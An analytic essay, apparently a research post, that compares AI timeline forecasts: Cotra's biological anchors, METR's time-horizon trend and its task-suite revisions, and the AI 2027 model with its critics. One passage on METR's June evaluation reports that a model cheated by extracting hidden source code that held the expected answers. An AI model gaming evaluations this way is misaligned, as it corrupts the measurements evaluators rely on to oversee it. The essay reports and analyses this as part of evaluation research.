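|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (assumption, Crox) | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6 (assumption, Alexander) | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 4.7 (as above, but with the image study's unadjusted rate for algorithms) | 18.0 | 2038 |
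| 8.3 (as above, but with algorithms improving 3-fold a year) | 13.1 | 2033 |
| 10.7 (data, Alexander) | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 12 (data, Crox) | 11.1 | 2031 |

The two data-based rates give dates about seven months apart, so the disagreement between them hardly matters. The two versions of the assumption give dates almost nine years apart, which makes it unclear how large the original error was. The formula also assumes constant growth, while Cotra had spending growth slow after 2025. This is one reason her actual median was later than 2042.

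Starting from Alexander's 3.6, correcting algorithmic progress alone moves the date by eight and a half years. Correcting physical compute as well moves it by less than another year and a half. About three and a half of the eight and a half years come from Cotra's decision to slow the rate she found in the image study. The other five come from the study itself, which measured slower progress than Epoch AI later found in leading models. Alexander attributes the slower progress to matching a 2012 image classifier being an easy task by then, with little room left for improvement.

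The anchors, on which Cotra had spent most of her time, mattered much less. At 3.6-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only 1.8 years. The blogger nostalgebraist objected early on that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things", though he mainly disputed the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also criticised her for giving hardware prices and algorithmic progress single values instead of ranges, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

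### Whether anyone can measure algorithmic progress

The threefold annual improvement in algorithms, which Alexander treats as what actually happened, is also an estimate. Epoch AI's later best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. At twofold, the calculation above gives 2034 instead of 2032, and at tenfold it gives 2028.

Part of the difficulty is that some algorithms help more as training runs get larger, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. The paper's small-scale tests of individual innovations, combined with estimates from other studies, accounted for less than 100-fold, or at most 1.5-fold a year. Most of the remaining gain appeared only when the researchers allowed for the effect of scale.

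Cotra's assumed gain of roughly 1.3-fold a year is not far from what the innovations achieve at small scale, but it is much too low for leading models trained with rapidly growing compute, which are the models her forecast depends on.

The distinction matters for future dates. Suppose physical compute has grown 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold. In one model, efficiency improves with the passage of time. In another, it improves only through larger training runs, so effective compute equals physical compute raised to the power of 1.86. Both models fit the past equally well. Suppose physical compute growth then slows to 1.5-fold a year, as it does by the early 2030s in the most cautious of Crox's scenarios.

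| | Gains come with time | Gains come with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth in effective compute | 10.8-fold a year | 10.8-fold a year |
| Growth after the slowdown | 4.5-fold a year | 2.1-fold a year |
| Years for a further 200,000-fold increase | 8 | 16 |

The truth probably lies between these extremes, since researchers do find improvements that work at any scale. Historical data on leading models can't show where. Experiments that train old and new designs at several sizes are more informative, but they can't match the scale of the largest training runs. Crox also mentions that some gains come from adjusting the settings of a particular model and may not carry over to the next one, so counting them as lasting progress would make the trend look too fast.

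### Whether a date of 2030 validates the model

According to Alexander, putting Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model gives a date of 2030, which "matches the current vibes". He finds this encouraging for forecasting, because correcting one or two numbers in a six-year-old framework produces a forecast that looks sensible today.

Crox's new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. He also estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Combined with his estimate of those systems' effective compute and Davidson's assumptions about the gap, this cut the requirement for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, a 5,000-fold reduction. Together, the two changes moved the date to late 2028. Crox then slowed the growth in compute by hand to allow for its cost and wrote three scenarios in a spreadsheet outside Davidson's model.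 Their dates were 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, which average about 2030.

Crox chose the 2.5% by judgement, based partly on tests by METR and interviews with researchers. He admitted that it was hard to ground in data and that anything from 1% to 10% was defensible. He called the second change debatable and attributed only about half of the shift in the date to measured growth.

Correcting the inputs is legitimate. Hausfather and colleagues did something similar when they separated errors about emissions from errors about the climate's response, but they could then compare the corrected projections with measured temperatures. AI that can do all cognitive work has not arrived, so Alexander could compare the corrected model only with other forecasters' opinions. Those forecasters had seen the same data centres and improving models, and some had used similar calculations, so their agreement with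 the corrected model adds little independent evidence.

The testable parts have had mixed results. Training runs became far more expensive, as Cotra predicted, and compute remained central to AI progress. Alexander says METR's results rule out the shortest horizon, but those results don't test Cotra's horizons directly, because METR's tasks measure what AI can do after training, not how long feedback took during training.

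Crox's own forecasts provide a newer test. He expected leading AI companies' revenue to grow 3- to 10-fold in 2025, and the AI Futures Project's figure of 4.1-fold is within that range. In his fastest scenario, AI could do every task by the end of 2026, which is less than a month away, and it can't yet. In his central scenario, AI can do all of its own research by the end of 2028, which he predicted well before anyone could know the outcome.

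### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, rejected the method altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay opens with Moravec's failed 1988 forecast. Yudkowsky argued that the compute a task requires depends on how one does it, so the amount that a brain or evolution used is a poor guide to what a machine would need. He also expected researchers to find new methods whose effects would not fit a steady rate of algorithmic progress.

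One of Yudkowsky's challenges in effect tests that rate against history. As Alexander's 2022 post describes it, the challenge is to play professional-level Go with the techniques of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, which beat leading players a decade later. That should be about enough compute if algorithmic progress only halves the amount required every two or three years. If the older techniques would fail even with far more compute, treating algorithmic progress as a simple multiplier misses something important. The finding that transformers gain more at larger scale supports Yudkowsky on this point.

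Holden Karnofsky defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He argued that most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how transformative AI would be developed. She had estimated when enough compute would become affordable for one way of building it, and other ways might work sooner.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that the timelines were too long. Yudkowsky had reasoned that transformative AI would come sooner either because existing methods worked quickly or because someone invented better ones. So far existing methods have worked quickly, and Alexander saw no new paradigm up to early 2026. He thinks the gains from letting models use more computation before answering, which appeared around 2024, are too small to count as one. Others see them as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

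Yudkowsky offered little that anyone could score in the same way. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he summarised his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He said he had called the timelines too long only because critics wanted to know the direction of the error. A commenter there objected that he had made predictions, including an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Yudkowsky also guessed that human-level AI would take "surprisingly" long to arrive.

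### The charge that the answer came first

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made a different criticism, suggesting that social pressure might have largely settled the date in advance, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable answer. The commenter attributed this to the motivated reasoning that affects most people, not to dishonesty.

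Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him less inclined to believe this. He said the image study was the only measurement of its kind when Cotra wrote, so she had little freedom to choose another number. Even if she had adjusted its rate in the other direction, the forecast would still have been too late.

He overstates how little freedom Cotra had. She listed halving times from 13 to 36 months, and chose 42 months for the lifetime anchor. The reader also pointed to an update she published in 2022, in which about five changes shortened her timelines. None was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, and she attributed most of them to further thought and discussion rather than events. By then her median was 2040. The model could therefore have produced an earlier date in several ways.

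Several choices in the 2020 report pushed its forecast date later. Cotra slowed algorithmic progress, removed the lowest compute estimates, left the evolution anchor high and assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if all the anchors failed. She gave a reason for each choice, and a careful forecaster with no date in mind might have made the same ones. But one would also expect this pattern if a date in the 2050s had felt safer than one in the 2030s.

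The $1 billion figure for a training run is evidence against the charge that Cotra chose her numbers to look respectable. It was far above what superforecasters expected even two years later, and a smaller number would probably have looked more respectable. Her 2022 update also came before ChatGPT, when short timelines were much less popular.

Kokotajlo recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that using the model had changed his intuitions, but agreed that people strongly tend to fit models to what they already believe.

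## METR's time-horizon trend

Cotra and Davidson both had to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would require, and neither could check the estimate. METR's trend is based on which tasks AI systems complete, which can be observed. METR converts each system's results into a time horizon and fits a straight line to the logarithms of these horizons. The line has only two parameters, its level and its slope. In March 2025, the slope implied that the time horizon doubled every seven months. By November 2026, the reported doubling time was 3.6 months. Several forecasts of full AI automation use the trend as an input.

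### From tasks to a horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do timed, self-contained computer tasks. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR leaves out the failures and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the human time is the cube root of their product, or 60 minutes.

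The AI attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the AI's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person t minutes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here α reflects how capable the AI is, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

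OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply a β of about 0.57, so each doubling of task length divided GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8. On a 4.5-hour task, the curve predicts a 36% chance of success.

The curve averages over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that the human completion times reflect someone new to a project. An employee who already knows the code would usually be faster.

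Using an 80% success rate instead of 50% makes GPT-5's horizon 5.5 times shorter, which at a seven-month doubling time puts any milestone about 17 months later. METR finds that the trend has a very similar slope at both success rates. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be very sensitive to any faulty ones.

### The line and where it starts

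The trend is

log2(horizon) = a + b × release date

and the doubling time is 1/b. In the March 2025 results, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. That is 10.6 doublings in six years, or one every 6.8 months, close to METR's fitted value of seven.

METR also tried a straight line through the horizons themselves and a hyperbola, which, like Roodman's growth equation, reaches infinity at a finite date. For the models released up to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because the horizons show no sign of levelling off and small changes in early data can greatly change the curve's ceiling.

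In March 2025, METR already noted that the trend might have sped up, with horizons doubling every three to five months since 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that this rested on only six data points. By August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. A forecaster could therefore defend several slopes, depending on which years they considered most relevant.

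### What version 1.1 changed

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original task suite in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which made little difference to the results.

The table gives the doubling time in days for each task suite and starting year. The last column uses the new doubling times to calculate how long after November 2025 an AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or about 170 hours. The calculation starts from the 5.3 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025.

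| First models included | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Months to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 | 32 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 22 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 15 |

The identical figures in the top row are weaker confirmation than they look, because METR retested only 14 of its 33 models and the longest trend still uses the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The recent trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell while those for newer ones rose. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214. These models came out about 29 months apart, so the doubling time measured between them fell from 188 days to 148, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the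 new suite better overall, which is reasonable, but task selection is still a structural choice that affects the slope.

### Errors in the human times

Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 have times measured from people doing them. In the whole suite, 29% of tasks rely on an expert's estimate instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

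ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since people fail more often at tasks that would have taken them a long time. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

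The slope is stable because multiplying every horizon by the same number raises or lowers the whole line without tilting it. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, this factor shifts a forecast date by about five months.

An error that affects only the long tasks is more serious, because it changes the doubling time. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon in version 1.1 rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, doubling every 151 days. If experts had overestimated how long the long tasks take by a factor of two, the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 160 minutes and the doubling time 179 days. A related possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

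### How far the tasks reach

METR can locate a model's horizon only if the suite contains tasks that the model fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the expanded suite was nearly saturated. The confidence interval for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

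In the June evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
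| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Counting cheating as failure is the sensible default, but it can understate what a model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

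On 20 November 2026, METR released a suite with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

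The update also included tasks that require judgement and that no program can mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

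The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks the trend badly overstates what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal research tasks. He estimated that the 80% horizon on these tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Naam's comparison derived those higher estimates by converting the models' scores on a broader capability index into time horizons, not from METR measurements.

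At the current doubling time, a constant gap of that size would make the line's dates about a year and a half too early for real work, but its slope would still be right. Naam also finds that the gap has roughly tripled since June, which would mean the horizon on real work is growing more slowly than METR's line. A few months of data from two companies can't establish a trend, but anyone using the line to forecast the automation of whole jobs needs to justify extending it from tidy tasks to messy ones.

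### Which slope predicted better

Models released after March 2025 provide an out-of-sample test. The table below projects the time horizon forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using METR's later figure of 56 minutes for that model. One projection uses METR's seven-month doubling time, and the other uses four months, the middle of the faster range that METR mentioned. The measurements come from the original suite.

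| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.3 hours | 4.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |

The four-month doubling time was much closer both times, although the intervals are wide enough to include the seven-month projections. The six-year trend used more data, but growth had sped up, so the older points made its forecast worse. Nobody could have been confident in March 2025 that growth had sped up, because the faster slope depended on six models.

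The doubling times from version 1.1 can be tested in the same way against the models of late 2026. METR published its measurements in November, but GPT-6 Astra was available in September, so the table gives both months. The starting point is again the 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Doubling time | Projection for mid-September 2026 | Projection for 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 15 hours | 19 hours |
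| 131 days (models since 2023) | 25 hours | 36 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 53 hours | 89 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours. The 196-day line was clearly too slow, and the result falls between the other two lines or close to the 131-day line, depending on the release date. This test is looser than the one for 2025 because the tasks changed between the start and the end, and the starting figure could be wrong by a factor of two.

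People who worked closely with the data also underestimated the pace. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who works at METR, calculates that the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster's predictions for software engineering looked much too conservative a month after they were made. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their compute on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than 89 days but shorter than 131, so it doesn't settle whether the slowdown has begun.

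### A curve instead of a straight line

METR's logistic formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log2(t) with a flexible curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2(t))

The curve f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. It can bend but never falls, and it is the same for every AI. METR had tried flexible curves before, but they did not improve on the logistic formula, probably because METR fitted a separate curve to each AI.

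A second version of their model also gives each task its own hidden difficulty and allows for similarities among related tasks. It treats repeated attempts at a task as partly redundant, because an AI tends to succeed every time or fail every time. An AI got the same result on all its attempts at a task in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, and that difficulty rises roughly in a straight line outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

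To check that the curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group using a model fitted to the other four. Both of their versions did better than the logistic formula on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the re-analysis has little effect on the current level of the trend line. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate horizons, so its method did not build in the exponential trend.

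They also found that METR's horizons are close to a rescaled version of α, the measure of an AI's overall ability, and closer to it than to the corrected horizons. METR's chart may therefore be tracking steady growth in ability on its tasks. Extending the line then requires assuming that ability keeps growing at the same rate and that the conversion from ability to hours stays the same.

The second assumption has little support for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest they analysed. If the current horizon is 40 hours and ability keeps growing at the rate that now doubles the horizon every 131 days, a horizon of one working month is about nine months away. If difficulty rises twice as steeply with human time beyond 40 hours, the wait becomes 18 months, and if it rises half as steeply, 4.5 months. METR's existing data can't show which is right, and a logistic fit to the new tasks would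 not reveal a change in slope. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting difficulty against human time whenever METR adds longer tasks.

### Calendar time or compute

Even a perfectly measured line leaves open why the horizon grows. In their compute-based forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on effective compute and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If spending on training and experiments grows in step, their equations reduce to

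horizon growth = k × (1 + r) × compute growth

where k is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms, and r is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in experimental compute. To make a forecast, they need only the product k × (1 + r), which they get by dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth.

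Suppose compute and the time horizon have both doubled every seven months, and compute growth then falls by half. The effect on the horizon depends on what caused its earlier growth.

| What drives the horizon | Past doubling time | Doubling time after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time alone | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half calendar time, half compute | 7 months | 9.3 months |
| Compute alone | 7 months | 14 months |

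All three explanations give exactly the same past horizons because, when compute grows by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm is a linear function of the date.

In Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of different-sized Llama and Qwen models, a single value of k explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within model families, and 95% after they allowed for the large Llama models having too little training data for their size. But they inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks instead of running METR's tasks. The experiment also estimates only k, so it can't show whether algorithms would keep improving at the same pace with less compute, which is the main point on which the two forecasts disagree.

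The forecast delay for one-month tasks at 80% reliability is seven years because that milestone comes late even on the trend without a slowdown. If the growth rate halves in 2028, a milestone that was one year away takes two years, and one that was five years away takes ten. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the trend's slope before 2028. Whitfill and colleagues used the trend since 2019, which has AI completing one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. If the 50% horizon is instead 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one month in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. If the 80% horizon remains about 5.5 times shorter, as it was for GPT-5, it would reach one month in early 2028, so the slowdown would have little time to delay it.

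The faster trend also fits poorly with the compute-based model. Under that model, compute would have had to grow 50% faster for the doubling time to fall from 196 days to 131, but Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute grew at a steady rate from 2018 to 2025. Either part of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks, or something other than the quantity of compute sped up progress, possibly new training methods or research by AI.

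There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), concludes that this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, since extra research labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress. He still thinks a shortage of compute could limit progress later, especially if many better algorithms work only in larger training runs. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence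 that METR found most informative.

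## The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, weeks after METR published its time-horizon trend, the AI Futures Project built a forecast on it. The group's scenario, *AI 2027*, describes month by month how AI might take over programming, and then AI research, during 2027. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who was then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, explained the timing in a supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which estimated when a company would have a Superhuman Coder. They defined this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and that is efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

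In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said that 2027 was roughly Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing the scenario in 2024. The scenario's date did not come from this model. The timelines forecast came late in the project, when moving the story by a year would have meant rewriting much of it. Lifland described the forecast as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

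### Extending the trend

The first method starts from METR's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. The forecasters calculate how long it will take for this time horizon to reach the length a Superhuman Coder needs. They add time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtract a little because companies have better models than the ones they release. The table gives their medians, with 80% ranges in brackets. A year here means 2,000 hours of work.

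| Parameter | Lifland | Jurkovic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | METR's measurement, with no range |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgement |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same | Judgement between measured trends |
| Chance that growth is exponential, faster or slower | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% | Judgement |
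| Change in each doubling if growth is faster | 10% shorter | Same | Judgement, with no range |
| Time to become fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same | Price trends, adjusted by judgement |
| Companies' lead over public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same | Judgement |
| Speed of algorithmic progress once the coder exists | 8.5x (2.5 to 40) | 5.5x (2 to 20) | Judgement |

The forecasters chose a doubling time of 4.5 months as a compromise between the longer-term trend, which was more robust, and recent trends, which were faster. METR's data gave a doubling time of seven months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, and a separate programming benchmark gave 2.5 months.

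To set his ten-year requirement, Lifland first guessed that an AI would need to handle six-month tasks in real work. He then raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones, and because the people METR timed were neither the best programmers nor familiar with the code. The top of his range for the requirement is more than 14,000 times the bottom.

The last row of the table matters because the model allows AI to speed up its own development. Algorithmic progress, which the forecasters treat as half of all AI progress, starts about 1.1 times as fast as it would without the speed-up and accelerates as the AI approaches being a Superhuman Coder. A computer draws a value for each parameter from its range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. With Lifland's ranges, the median date was August 2027, and 80% of the dates fell between October 2025 and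 2039.

### Adding up the gaps

The second method, which Lifland trusted more, starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering problems. The forecasters estimated when AI would roughly match the best human score on it. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and guessed how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of guesses.

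| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

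The sums are only a rough guide, because the ranges are skewed and adding the medians does not give the median of the total. Still, they show how much careful people can differ. FutureSearch expected AI to master long tasks sooner than Lifland did, but its total is 32 months longer.

There was little data to settle such differences. To estimate the feedback gap, Lifland guessed three ranges, one for the effect of removing automatic scoring and two to adjust that estimate. He had OpenAI's o3-mini combine them and accepted its answer, 0.8 to 45 months, because it seemed about right.

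With this method, the median date for a Superhuman Coder was December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After they allowed for factors outside both methods, such as geopolitics, their medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033. These all fall after March 2027, when a Superhuman Coder appears in the scenario, although 2027 was among the most likely single years.

### A curve that reaches infinity

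In the faster-than-exponential case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. If T is the first doubling time and each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

With r at 0.9, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time for all doublings can never exceed T / 0.1, or ten times the first doubling time. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029, 45 months after April 2025, regardless of its initial length.

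titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, made this a central objection in June 2025. titotal is a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist who read both the write-up and the code. A Reddit user had tried changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The table shows why, leaving out any speed-up from AI research and the adjustments for cost and for unreleased models.

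| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Months, exponential | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 45.8 | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |

Lifland and Jurkovic disagree greatly about the horizon needed, but this makes a difference of only eight months on the accelerating curve, compared with more than two years on the exponential.

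The forecasters published a full reply in December 2025, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon should have a far longer doubling time than one with a 15-minute horizon. On that assumption, the same curve would take about 160 years to climb from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes.

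This is a fair defence against the absurd example, but the date still depends on the first doubling time and on the assumption that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. Across the forecasters' range for the first doubling time, the curve reaches infinity after 25 to 90 months. If each doubling were 5% shorter instead, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months rather than 45, and if each were 15% shorter, after 30.

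titotal therefore found it "crazy" that the model had no range for the 10%. Lifland added one in an update dated May 2025, which went public in June, after titotal had written most of the critique. It moved his median by only a month. A range on both sides of the old value mostly widens a forecast instead of shifting its middle, so the small change does not mean the parameter is unimportant.

### Why growth should accelerate at all

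The write-up gave several reasons for expecting faster-than-exponential growth, including that doublings had recently sped up and that people seem to find it easier to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. The 10% figure implies that the jump from one month to two takes about 37% less progress than the jump from one day to two. titotal doubted this, partly because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of year-long ones.

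The forecasters argued in a footnote that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them, and that adjusting for this would make the trend look even more superexponential. titotal showed that the adjustment would more likely make it look less so, since shrinking delays make progress between releases look faster than it was. The forecasters dropped the argument and also agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence.

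The forecasters now argue mainly that an AI better than people at every coding task would succeed no matter how long a task takes a person, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon that only doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon's growth has to accelerate at some point. titotal objected that an infinite horizon would mean completing tasks that take a person forever. The forecasters replied that the horizon is defined relative to people, so an AI only needs to be able to do everything people can.

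Even if this is right, it is only a reason to expect growth to accelerate eventually, not to expect the acceleration to start at 15 minutes or run at 10% per doubling. Lifland later tested the 10% figure by estimating how hard various doublings would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons. He felt that the acceleration would become substantial at horizons between weeks and months. He found no equally simple formula that was better, and kept this one for the model's successor, with a median of 8%.

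He told AXRP that he chose the 45% weight so that the two cases would count equally. He had thought growth should probably accelerate, but he knew of little empirical support for this and many others disagreed. He now thinks the weight should have been higher.

### The hindcast and the bug behind it

titotal also ran the model backwards, which the forecasters had not done. This hindcast implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022 because AI was helping with research. Jurkovic's own estimate in the same write-up was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. With the research speed-up included, the accelerating curve also missed METR's historical horizons badly.

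A programming error caused much of this. The code had to interpolate the speed multiplier for algorithmic progress between 1.1 at the start and Lifland's 8.5 at the end. Lifland meant only the part above 1 to grow exponentially, but the code applied the exponential to the whole multiplier.

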